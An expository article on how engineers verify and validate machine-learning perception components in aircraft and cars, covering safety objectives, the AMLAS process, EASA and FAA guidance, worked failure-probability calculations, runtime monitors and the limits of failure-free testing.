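# Verification and Validation of Machine-Learning Components in Safety-Critical Systems, and the Role of Runtime Monitors

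## Verification, validation and learned components

Before a system goes into service, engineers verify that it meets its stated requirements and validate that those requirements, and the finished system, are right for the intended use. Both tasks have become harder since makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices began to include learned components. A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians, together with the software that prepares the network's inputs and processes its outputs. The difficulty matters most in safety-critical systems, which *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, by the NASA researcher Goodloe, defines as those whose failure could result in loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment.

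NASA's systems engineering handbook describes verification as proof that the makers built the product right, and validation as proof that they built the right product. Verification supplies evidence that the system meets every "shall" statement in its specification. Validation shows that the system works as its users expect in the environment where they will use it. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to aircraft makers, validation starts earlier, with the requirements. Developers should establish that these are complete and correct, as well as verify that the design meets them.

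A pedestrian detector in a car can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the detector is required to find at least 99 per cent of pedestrians up to 50 metres away (a recall of 99 per cent). Engineers run it on recordings with 10,000 such pedestrians and it finds 9,930, so, leaving sampling error aside, it meets the requirement. Now suppose the manufacturer sells the car for use on country roads at 100 km/h. If the system takes half a second to react and then brakes steadily at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs about 78 metres to stop, 14 before the brakes act and 64 after. A pedestrian 50 metres away is already too close. In a town at 50 km/h, the car needs only 23 metres, so a detection range of 50 metres is more than enough. The fault on country roads is in the 50-metre requirement, not in the detector or the test, so more testing against that requirement would not reveal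 it.

Requirements errors are not rare. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, found that essentially all the flight software failures in incident reports came from improper requirements, and none from programming errors. His evidence covers only errors that caused an incident, because companies do not publish their internal data, but these are the errors that every earlier check missed.

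### Hazards, safety objectives and assurance levels

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. Aviation engineers usually call it a failure condition. The FAA classifies failure conditions by the severity of their effects and sets a safety objective for each class, which is the highest acceptable probability of the condition. This probability is an average per flight hour, calculated by dividing the probability that the condition occurs during a typical flight by the length of that flight in hours.

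Severity also determines the assurance level, which is how rigorous the development work must be. For aircraft software, the levels come from DO-178, a set of industry guidelines whose version B dates from 1992 and version C from 2012. At each level, developers must meet a number of objectives for planning, reviewing, testing and documenting the software, and Rushby gives the counts for version B.

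| Severity | Typical effect | Safety objective, per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 28 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | 57 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 65 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A | 66 |

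According to the FAA, the one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that design problems in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave an allowed rate of one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowed rate equally among them. The FAA treats the result as an aid to judgement. An applicant who meets the number still fails if experience shows that the condition can occur, and no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition.

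The severity of a failure depends on what else could prevent the harm. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a learned component that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis, so that the system can warn the crew. The paper classifies loss of the warning as minor, with an objective of one in a thousand per flight hour, because the pilots are already looking out for the signs.

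The operational design domain (ODD) and the assurance case limit any such claim. The ODD is the stated set of conditions for which engineers design the system. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a driving system designed only for freeways, by day and in good weather. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) divides it into claims, arguments, evidence, context and assumptions. The assumptions deserve a close reading because a claim that the designers have eliminated every identified hazard, for example, may rest on the assumption that they identified every credible one.

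### How engineers check conventional software

In conventional development, engineers analyse the hazards, write down what the system must do, and refine these requirements until they specify exactly which output each input should produce. Goodloe calls the result an actionable specification. A formal version consists of a condition ψ on the starting state and a condition φ on the final state, and a program is correct if, whenever ψ holds at the start, it finishes in a state where φ holds. At each step of refinement, developers must show traceability, meaning that they can link every part of the design, code and tests to the higher-level requirement it serves.

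A requirement might read "if the aircraft is below 500 feet and the landing gear is up, sound the warning". A programmer implements this as one decision with two conditions. Testers, working from the requirement rather than the code, write cases for low and high altitude with the gear up and down, then measure which parts of the code those cases exercised. For the most critical software, the guidelines call for a demanding measure, modified condition/decision coverage. Among other things, it requires every decision to take every outcome and every condition in it to be both true and false at some point. Rushby points out that this combination is useful because the tests come from the requirements and the measurement comes from the code, so a gap in coverage reveals either a requirement too vague to generate the missing test or code that serves no requirement.

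None of this yields a failure probability, and the authorities do not ask for one. The FAA's reason is practical. Engineers can test a simple system exhaustively, but with a complex one they may be unable to determine all the states, or may face far too many tests. They therefore work to find and remove errors, with more rigour where a failure would be more severe. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) stresses a reason of principle, that software does not corrode or fatigue, and cites the warning in DO-178C that development to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate". Standards bodies disagree about this, and IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, recommends statistical testing of software.

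The arrangement leaves a puzzle, which Rushby calls a conundrum: the safety objectives are probabilities, while the sixty-odd objectives for software all concern correctness. Why should more evidence of correctness mean a lower chance of failure? Littlewood and Strigini (2014) answer that the link is indirect. Assurance gives confidence that faults are rare, and from this people infer that failures are improbable. Rushby writes the inference as a product:

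P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

Perfect software, in Rushby's sense, never suffers a safety failure however long it runs. Aviation authorities in effect set the second factor to 1 and focus entirely on making the first small. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect, which sets the first factor to 1, and have engineers run random tests until they show that the second is below about one in a thousand. Rushby doubts that the aviation route achieves as much as the one-in-a-billion figure implies. Based on the record of incidents, he thinks level A work may reduce the chance of imperfection only to about one in ten thousand.

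### What learning removes

Engineers use machine learning largely for tasks where they cannot write the specification. Goodloe asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird, given gigabytes of bird photographs. "Pedestrian" is no easier to specify. It certainly includes a person on foot, perhaps also someone pushing a bicycle, a child in a pushchair or a road worker on their knees, and presumably not a figure on a poster. Even an agreed definition would not help much, because the component receives pixel values, and nobody knows how to write the definition as a condition on pixels.

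A set of labelled examples takes the place of the specification. The National Academies observe that this set will always be incomplete, since nobody can gather data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, that the right response to an input between two training examples lies between the responses to those examples. Some learning algorithms satisfy this assumption poorly.

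Learned components also lack traceability. In the landing-gear program, a reviewer can point to a line and name the requirement behind it. In a neural network, the training algorithm adjusts all the weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, to reduce the error over all the examples together. One weight may affect the response to pedestrians, kerbs and shadows, so a reviewer cannot trace it to a particular requirement. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), a working group from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, say the change arises because data, rather than instructions, determine a learned algorithm's behaviour. They count specifiability and verifiability among the main obstacles to certification. Coverage measures do not make up for the lost traceability. Testers can easily find inputs that activate every neuron,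 but Goodloe considers the result not very meaningful because a network's code has so little branching.

The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear. In a conventional program, a rule about snow would be a line of code without a requirement, which a reviewer would question, but the network has no such line to review.

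The loss is uneven, though. Engineers can check the software that carries out the network's multiplications in the ordinary way. Some learned functions also have good specifications. Goodloe cites ACAS Xu, a system that gives pilots avoiding manoeuvres when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers know how to build collision avoidance by conventional means, so they can write exact requirements to check a learned version against. Goodloe wants the industry to concentrate on such functions. Perception is harder because the examples are the only specification and no conventional method works well.

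The National Academies conclude that perception systems built with machine learning will never be perfect, so aviation's usual approach seems unavailable for them. The first factor in Rushby's product, the probability that the component is imperfect, is then 1, and the product equals the second factor, the probability that an imperfect component fails.

### How a deterministic network can have a failure probability

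The phrase seems at first to make no sense, because a network that no longer learns is a fixed function. As Pai puts it, the same input will always produce the same response, and that response will be right every time or wrong every time.

Chance enters through the inputs. Which image reaches the detector next depends on the road, the weather and the people about, and some images are more frequent than others. Pai defines the probability of failure as the long-run share of wrong responses when inputs occur with their natural frequencies:

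$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\, P(x)$$

Here X is the set of possible inputs, P(x) is the probability that input x occurs, and **1**<sub>f</sub>(x) equals 1 if the network f answers x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The sum therefore adds up the probabilities of exactly those inputs that the network gets wrong. (For continuous inputs an integral replaces the sum.)

A network's failure probability is defined only for a stated use. Suppose a car's camera can deliver only five images. Three of them make up 70, 20 and 8 per cent of what it delivers, and the network answers all three correctly. The other two, both taken at night in the rain, make up 1.5 and 0.5 per cent, and the network always gets them wrong. Its failure probability is 0.015 + 0.005 = 0.02. In a rainier city, where those two images make up 10 and 2 per cent, the same network's failure probability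 is 0.12, six times higher. Pai therefore treats a careful description of the input distribution P(x) as a key part of defining the operational design domain (ODD).

The same reasoning applies to ordinary software, although some people dispute it there. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fail on the next leap day. They argue that a program's chance of success varies between runs, because programs carry memory from one run to the next and their surroundings keep changing. The definition still holds, because 29 February is simply an input that the program did not receive in the first four years. But the example is a reason not to estimate the probability from past operation on the assumption that future inputs will be the same. Memory and changing surroundings are problems for learned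 components too. A network that processes each image separately has no memory, but the software around it may. The component in Pai's example, for instance, confirms a sign only after enough detections in a run of twelve images.

The sum also counts every wrong answer equally. A wrong output from a perception component, called a misperception, is hazardous only if it can lead to harm in the situation at hand. Missing a pedestrian on the far pavement is usually harmless, while missing one in the lane ahead may be fatal. To compare a component with a safety objective, engineers have to single out the hazardous misperceptions and convert a probability per image into one per hour or per trip.

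Aviation authorities seem to be moving towards asking for such numbers. Pai expects them to require a probability target for learned components in addition to an assurance level. The rules are at an early stage. In 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed a first set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported plans for a second proposal in 2026 that would adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

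### Runtime monitors

Since some wrong answers will remain, engineers often add a runtime monitor, which watches a component in operation and signals when the rest of the system should not trust its output. The system then switches to a fallback, such as braking or handing control to a person. In aircraft, Rushby explains, other systems ignore a component while its monitor is signalling, so a malfunction becomes a loss of function, which is often less serious. Goodloe notes that a monitor can check whether an aircraft has stayed inside a permitted area, but not whether a classifier was right to report a Persian cat. Monitors for perception therefore rely on indirect signs of trouble, which may be in the input, inside the network or in its output. A monitor is transparent if a person can read and check its decision rules, for example "do not trust the detector beyond 40 metres in rain at night".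 A reviewer can trace such a rule to a requirement, but cannot do this for the weights of the network it guards. Monitors also miss some errors and raise false alarms, and a car that brakes at every false alarm endangers the traffic behind it.

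## How engineers verify and validate a learned component

Engineers draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code and up the other through tests, each of which checks one level of the design. A learned component needs further steps because its training data define much of the behavior that a specification would define in conventional software.

A group at the University of York developed one set of such steps, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides AMLAS into six stages and applies them to a component that detects stop signs for a self-driving car. EASA's equivalent is learning assurance, the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process.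 *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes how learning assurance adds a second V, covering data and training, to the first to make a W. In the version of the W diagram that EASA published with the company Daedalean (EASA, 2021), engineers check the network after training and again after installing it on the hardware that will run it.

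The two schemes complement each other. EASA lists objectives but does not specify the tools and processes for meeting them (Werner, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*). AMLAS is a process that produces a safety case, which is an assurance case specifically about safety.

| Stage | A person decides | A tool computes | Resulting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
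| 1. Scoping | What the component does, where it will operate and which hazards it can contribute to | How failures of parts combine into failures of the system | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | Which measures and thresholds express those requirements | What happens in a simulated system that obeys them | Machine-learning requirements, validation results |
| 3. Data | What the data must contain and how to label them | Number of examples per class and condition | Data requirements, data log, validation results |
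| 4. Training | Which type of network to use and which trained version to keep | The weights, and scores on internal test data | Development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Which difficult cases to include | Scores on data the developers have not seen | Verification results |
| 6. Deployment | Which assumptions about hardware and surroundings matter | The same scores on the target hardware | Assumptions log, integration test results |

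Engineers usually repeat some of the stages. For instance, if the component performs poorly in fog at stage 5, they may return to stage 3 for more images.

### From a hazard to a requirement

Engineers start with how detection errors affect the car. If the car misses a stop sign, it may enter a junction at speed. If it reports a sign that is not there, it may brake suddenly and the car behind may hit it. Paterson and colleagues suggest basing the acceptable number of misses, for example per 1,000 miles, on a careful and competent human driver. Dividing that number by the number of stop signs on a typical 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing each sign. The camera takes many images of a sign as the car approaches, so engineers then decide in how many of them the component must detect the sign.

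The worked example ends with three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of frames where one is within 80 metres. It must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of frames and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The 80 metres, like the pedestrian detector's 50-metre range, depends on assumptions about speed and braking. A car travelling at 80 km/h on a wet road needs about 73 metres to stop if it takes half a second to react and then brakes at only 4 metres per second squared. That leaves a third of a second to collect the images. At 100 km/h the car needs 110 metres, which is more than the 80 available.

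At stage 2, engineers turn these requirements into something they can measure on a trained network. Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The average precision for one type of sign is the area under a curve that plots precision, the share of reported signs that are real, against recall, the share of real signs that the detector reports. The mean is taken over all types of sign. This measure combines all three requirements, since a report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true one sufficiently.

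A detector can meet the combined requirement and still fail one of the original ones. Suppose it finds 90 per cent of the signs with no false reports and never finds the other 10 per cent. Its average precision is exactly 0.90, which meets the combined requirement, but it falls short of the original 95 per cent. Paterson and colleagues say that developers must show that the threshold they choose satisfies the three original requirements, which they could not do for this detector. Engineers commonly check the translation of the requirements by having experts review it or by simulating a system that obeys the new requirements.

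The detector must also reach 0.90 throughout stated ranges of six conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, and general lighting, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view have three each, which makes 1,728 combinations.

### Deriving a requirement from a safety objective

Paterson and colleagues give the 95 per cent figure without the calculation behind it. Pai shows the calculation for a similar component, the No Entry sign detector in an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft.

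The calculation begins with a fault tree, a diagram of how part failures combine to cause a system failure. Engineers use it to divide the system's allowed failure probability among the parts. The detector's share is 4 in 10,000 per flight. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, so Pai uses half of that share, 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation, as the highest acceptable probability that the component fails to confirm a sign.

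The component has 12 images to find each sign in. At 30 knots, the highest taxiing speed, the aircraft travels about 46 metres during the 3 seconds allowed for the pilot to react and another 20 while braking. Detection starts at 85 metres. That leaves 19 metres, which the aircraft covers in about 1.2 seconds. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

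Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in any one image, and suppose that misses in different images are independent. The number of misses then follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of failure is

$$P(\text{sign not confirmed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The term in large brackets is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses. With p = 0.1, the probability of exactly 7 misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 0.000047. Exactly 8 misses add 0.000003, and the remaining terms add almost nothing. The total is 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the objective of 2 in 10,000. The total reaches the objective when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, or a recall of at least 0.9, and keeps the gap between 0.1 and 0.124 as a margin.

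The probability of failure is sensitive to small changes in these numbers. Doubling the miss rate to 0.2 raises it almost eighty-fold, to 39 in 10,000. If the software requires 7 detections instead of 6, a miss rate of 0.1 gives 5.4 failures in 10,000, which no longer meets the objective. Requiring fewer detections makes missed signs rarer but false alarms more likely.

Engineers can only estimate the true miss rate from a test, so Pai also calculates how many images the test needs:

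$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and true miss rates, and δ is the highest acceptable probability that the gap is larger. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. The formula then requires 26,393 independent images, drawn to represent the conditions of use. If the network misses no more than 10 per cent of them, engineers can take its true miss rate to be at most 0.112, which corresponds to about 1 failure in 10,000. The formula is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of the data, and other methods may need fewer images.

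The derivation covers only missed signs. Pai assumes a working camera and a scene with nothing the network could mistake for a No Entry sign. He accepts that leaving out false detections makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

### When misses come together

Independence means that a miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. This is implausible for 12 images of one sign taken within 1.2 seconds, because the sign, the light and any dirt on the lens are the same in all of them. Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated and do not satisfy the condition.

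Suppose that the network misses 1 per cent of signs in every image because they are faded, and finds all the others in every image. Its miss rate per image is 0.01, a tenth of what the requirement allows. But the component fails to confirm 1 sign in 100, which is 50 times the objective of 2 in 10,000. If the network also missed the other signs in 9 per cent of images, independently in each image, its overall miss rate would still be just under 0.1, and these misses would add fewer than 3 failures in 100,000. Almost all the failures would still come from the faded signs, which add only 0.01 to the average miss rate.

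Pai has two replies to the objection about independence. First, the requirements meet the objective because the calculation started from it. Second, the binomial model is used only to set the requirements. To verify the component, engineers must test it on real, correlated sequences against all ten requirements, and Pai expressly rules out using the binomial model for that step.

The second reply is sound as long as engineers test every item on the list. The first item is the objective itself, that the component must leave fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, and the component in the example fails this test. But the network meets the requirements on miss rate per image and recall, so a supplier who reported only those two results would seem to have met the target by a wide margin.

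Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a component that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong, and concludes that requirements derived from random misses describe the worst tolerable behaviour. If that conclusion refers to the miss rate per image, the example contradicts it. A network whose misses are concentrated on a few signs can be far more dangerous than another with the same rate.

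Engineers can find the problem in their existing data if they group the results by sign. At 12 images per sign, 26,400 images come from only 2,200 signs. The network in the example would miss about 22 of these signs in all 12 images, whereas by the binomial formula, at a miss rate of 0.1, even one failure to confirm would be unlikely. Showing that the component meets the objective would take far more signs.

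The York requirement on stop signs has a similar gap, because "95 per cent of frames" could be an average over all frames or a minimum for each sign. A detector that misses 5 signs in 100 in every frame where they appear could comply under the first reading but not the second. Whoever reviews the requirements at stage 2 should settle which is meant before anyone collects data.

### Data and labels

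Once the requirements are settled, engineers specify the data. EASA's objectives require them to define what complete, accurate and correctly labelled data means for the component, check the data against that definition, and document the process well enough to trace each version of the network back to the data used to develop it.

Paterson and colleagues group data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Each caused some trouble in the stop-sign example. The images came from Germany but the car was to drive in Britain, so staff had to remove those with signs that British roads do not use. For accuracy, the box around each sign had to contain the whole sign, including any part hidden from view. The labellers received training in this, and someone checked a random sample of their work, though reviewers can miss errors too.

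The balance requirement called for equal numbers of every type of sign. The data contained too many speed limit signs, so the engineers discarded some. It contained too few of the various wildlife warnings, so they merged these into a single class. The component can therefore no longer tell one wildlife sign from another, and somebody has to decide that the car does not need to distinguish them and record why. Completeness required examples of every workable combination of the six conditions, but images of heavy rain were scarce, so the engineers added synthetic ones.

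The engineers divide the data into three sets. Developers train the network on the first and compare trained versions on the second, the internal test data. Other people collect and manage the third, the verification data, which developers do not use until they consider a network ready for release. If developers could adjust the network to the verification data, good results on it would reflect only those adjustments.

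### Training and tests on held-out data

During training, software sets the weights, and people make choices such as the type of network and its starting weights. For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used type of network, and suggest starting from the weights of a network used earlier in an autonomous truck, because the driving scenes are similar. The developers record each choice and the reason for it in the development log.

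Because training involves chance, each run produces a different network, and several may meet the requirements. Developers can plot each network's missed signs against its false detections and discard any network that another beats on both counts. To choose among the rest, someone must judge how many false detections are worth accepting to avoid one missed sign.

Independent testers then run the chosen network on the verification data. Paterson and colleagues want these data to be difficult, so they add images from the extremes of each condition and combinations that trouble human drivers, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in poor light. They alter existing images where no suitable photographs are available.

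Difficult test data are good for finding faults but give a misleading failure probability, because they do not contain conditions in their natural proportions. Suppose a detector misses 20 per cent of signs in fog and 4 per cent otherwise. If fog makes up 40 per cent of the verification images, the measured miss rate is 10.4 per cent, but the miss rate on roads where fog makes up 2 per cent of images is 4.3 per cent. A team that follows both AMLAS and Pai's method therefore needs either a second data set with natural proportions or a record of how common each condition is in operation, so that it can weight the results.

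The testers can also look for the point where the network stops meeting its requirement. In an illustrative graph by Paterson and colleagues, performance falls as simulated fog thickens and drops below 0.90 at a fog level of 0.5. An expert on the ODD must then say whether the car will encounter thicker fog than that.

An EASA objective requires applicants to give a numerical bound on how far performance may fall between the development data and new inputs. Pai's calculation of 26,393 images is one way to obtain such a bound. It shows how much data can be needed to meet the objective, even for a component whose failure has only minor effects.

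### Target hardware, integration and validation

Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it to run on a small one in the car or aircraft. In the stop-sign example, the car needs a lighter software library that stores the weights with fewer digits, which can reduce the network's accuracy. The engineers therefore repeat the verification tests on the target hardware and compare that hardware with the assumptions logged during development.

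EASA similarly expects applicants to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. If they later change the hardware or software platform, they must work out which objectives to assess again, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers must test the software and hardware together to confirm that the installed network matches the trained one, because examining either separately is not enough.

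During integration, engineers connect the component to the camera, the software that prepares its images and the programs that use its output. AMLAS covers tests of whether the component still meets its requirements there, but not tests of the whole vehicle, for which Paterson and colleagues refer to other guidance. Most validation in the ODD happens in these later vehicle tests. Engineers test the complete car on the roads and in the weather it is intended for, and check whether it stops at stop signs. A trial on a fast, wet road would show that 80 metres is too short.

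Some hazards appear only in use. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer, whose developers had applied AMLAS. During deployment, people recognised a hazard that the design stages had missed. The system could correctly identify cancer in a tissue sample but mark too little of the tissue on its map. A test of classification alone would have counted this as a success. The developers had to go back to the hazard analysis of stage 1.

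Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends doses for sepsis patients, a wildfire alert and automatic braking for pedestrians. In the sepsis project, the difficulty came at the start, when clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counts as unsafe treatment. These projects show that teams can carry out the process in quite different fields, but not that the resulting components fail less often. Paterson and colleagues still list how to choose precise measures and how to justify data requirements among the open questions.

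### Where the rules stand, and what they ask of monitoring

AMLAS includes two forms of monitoring after deployment. Online monitoring checks the component against its requirements while it runs, so that the system can switch to another component or mode if necessary. Offline monitoring tracks changes in the operating environment and the organisation that could make the requirements out of date. Online monitoring is hard for perception because a car on the road has no labels to calculate its miss rate from. Paterson and colleagues consider how to develop suitable mechanisms another open question.

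Europe's new rules for AI in aviation are still proposals. EASA published the first, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers data-driven systems that assist people (Level 1) or work in a team with them (Level 2). Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments or published its second proposal.

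In a paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) includes performance monitoring in AI assurance and suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage worsening performance, changes in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA's guidance of March 2024, which the agency described as neither definitive nor detailed, also covers recording data in service. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the recordings are meant to monitor safe use, keep the safety assessment up to date and support accident investigations. They mention runtime monitors only as one of the emerging methods that EASA is exploring for meeting its objectives.

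Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications through special conditions based on this guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept only components trained in advance on labelled data, and none at assurance levels A or B. A component does not get a lower level for being a small part of a larger system. EASA could accept Pai's sign detector, because its failure would have only minor effects, but not a component whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

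In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its guidance and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or knowledge. It also extends the guidance to Level 3, advanced automation, where the person responsible may be remote or absent. Such a system cannot rely on a pilot to notice a sign that the detector missed, so it depends more on its monitor and fallback.

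The United States has proceeded case by case. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains principles but no detailed certification rules, and the agency settles new questions with each applicant in an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe how the FAA approved a method for certifying a small Collins neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose a function at level D, the least demanding level for which DO-178C sets objectives, so that they could work out what evidence to require without much risk. Collins supplied the network's design and ODD, a description of its data and training, and test results. Although the network was only part of a larger program, the FAA did not relax its requirements.

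The two authorities hope for a common standard, which the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE are writing jointly as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. The target publication date was June 2026 in slides from SAE International (2025) and 31 December 2026 on the working group's EUROCAE page. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. In its earlier statement of concerns, the committee named operational monitoring as one of the areas in which engineers must allow for the uncertainty of learned components.

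Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about the draft, which it thinks focuses more on the development process than on the finished component. The FAA would rather have applicants set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and its behaviour outside the ODD, and then show that the deployed system meets them. The six do not include monitoring in service. A team could document its data and training thoroughly and still miss the faded signs, which a sign-by-sign test of the finished component would find.

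For cars, Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with standards for the whole vehicle, such as ISO 21448. That standard covers hazards that arise without any part breaking down, for example when a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation. It also requires manufacturers to set up a process for monitoring vehicles in the field to find hazards unknown at release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, and AMLAS informed its development. It includes measures in the design of the surrounding system to contain a learned component's errors, such as a runtime monitor with a fallback.

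## What failure-free testing shows about reliability

Pai's binomial formula uses a known miss rate to calculate the probability that the component fails. A tester who has seen no failures in a set of trials must instead work out how high the component's failure probability could still be.

Suppose a component fails each trial independently with the same probability p. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, this chance is about 5 per cent, and it is smaller for any higher p. So if a component completes 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000.

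The general bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a component completes n independent trials without failing, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its probability of failure per trial, p, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation holds for small p, where ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the component fails once during the trials, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/n. For a system that runs continuously, hours of operation replace trials. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples, 3 and 4.6, for the reliability levels in IEC 61508.

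| Objective, per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | One copy running non-stop (95%) | 1,000 copies (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Pai's No Entry sign detector is allowed to leave at most 2 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed. The bound falls to this rate after 15,000 signs without a failure, where each sign counts once however many images the camera takes of it. That is almost seven times the 2,200 signs that would supply enough images for the miss-rate test.

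A good component could easily fail this longer test. A detector that leaves 0.5 signs in 10,000 unconfirmed, the rate that Pai's requirement implies, has a 47 per cent chance of handling 15,000 signs without a failure. To be fairly sure of passing, a supplier must either build a detector much better than the objective or test on more signs and allow for a few failures.

A 95 per cent confidence level does not mean a 95 per cent probability that the component is good enough, because the bound does not account for what engineers had reason to believe before testing. Suppose a company tests 100 candidate networks. Ten of them fail on average once in 100,000 trials, and the other 90 fail once in 1,000, which is just too often. Nearly all of the ten good networks will pass 3,000 trials without a failure, but so will four or five of the bad ones, so almost a third of the networks that pass will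 be bad. If most of the candidates had been good, the same test would have let through hardly any bad ones.

The inference from failure-free testing also rests on conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood consider hard to establish. Testers must notice every failure, one trial must not affect the next, and future inputs must have the same distribution as the test inputs. The last condition is often the weakest point for learned components. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a safety function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, far more than the standard seems to require. But an operating system carries information over from one input to the next, so the only plausible independent trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and any future run is very unlikely to repeat a past one exactly.

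### The argument against testing to a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not think it unreasonable to require a failure probability of one in a billion per flight hour. A system that met this requirement would still have about a 10 per cent chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems. They doubt, however, whether anyone can show that a system meets the requirement.

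In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software. In their simple model, a flight-control program receives a stream of inputs, perhaps ten a second, and has the same small probability of failing on each. They accept that the probability may vary during a flight, but testers would then have to estimate it separately for each stage, which would take even longer.

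In a life test, engineers run copies of a system until one fails. Butler and Finelli take an objective of one failure in a billion 10-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A system that just meets it runs for 10 billion hours on average before failing. The expected wait for a failure is therefore 1.1 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. Engineers can rarely afford to test more than ten copies of such systems.

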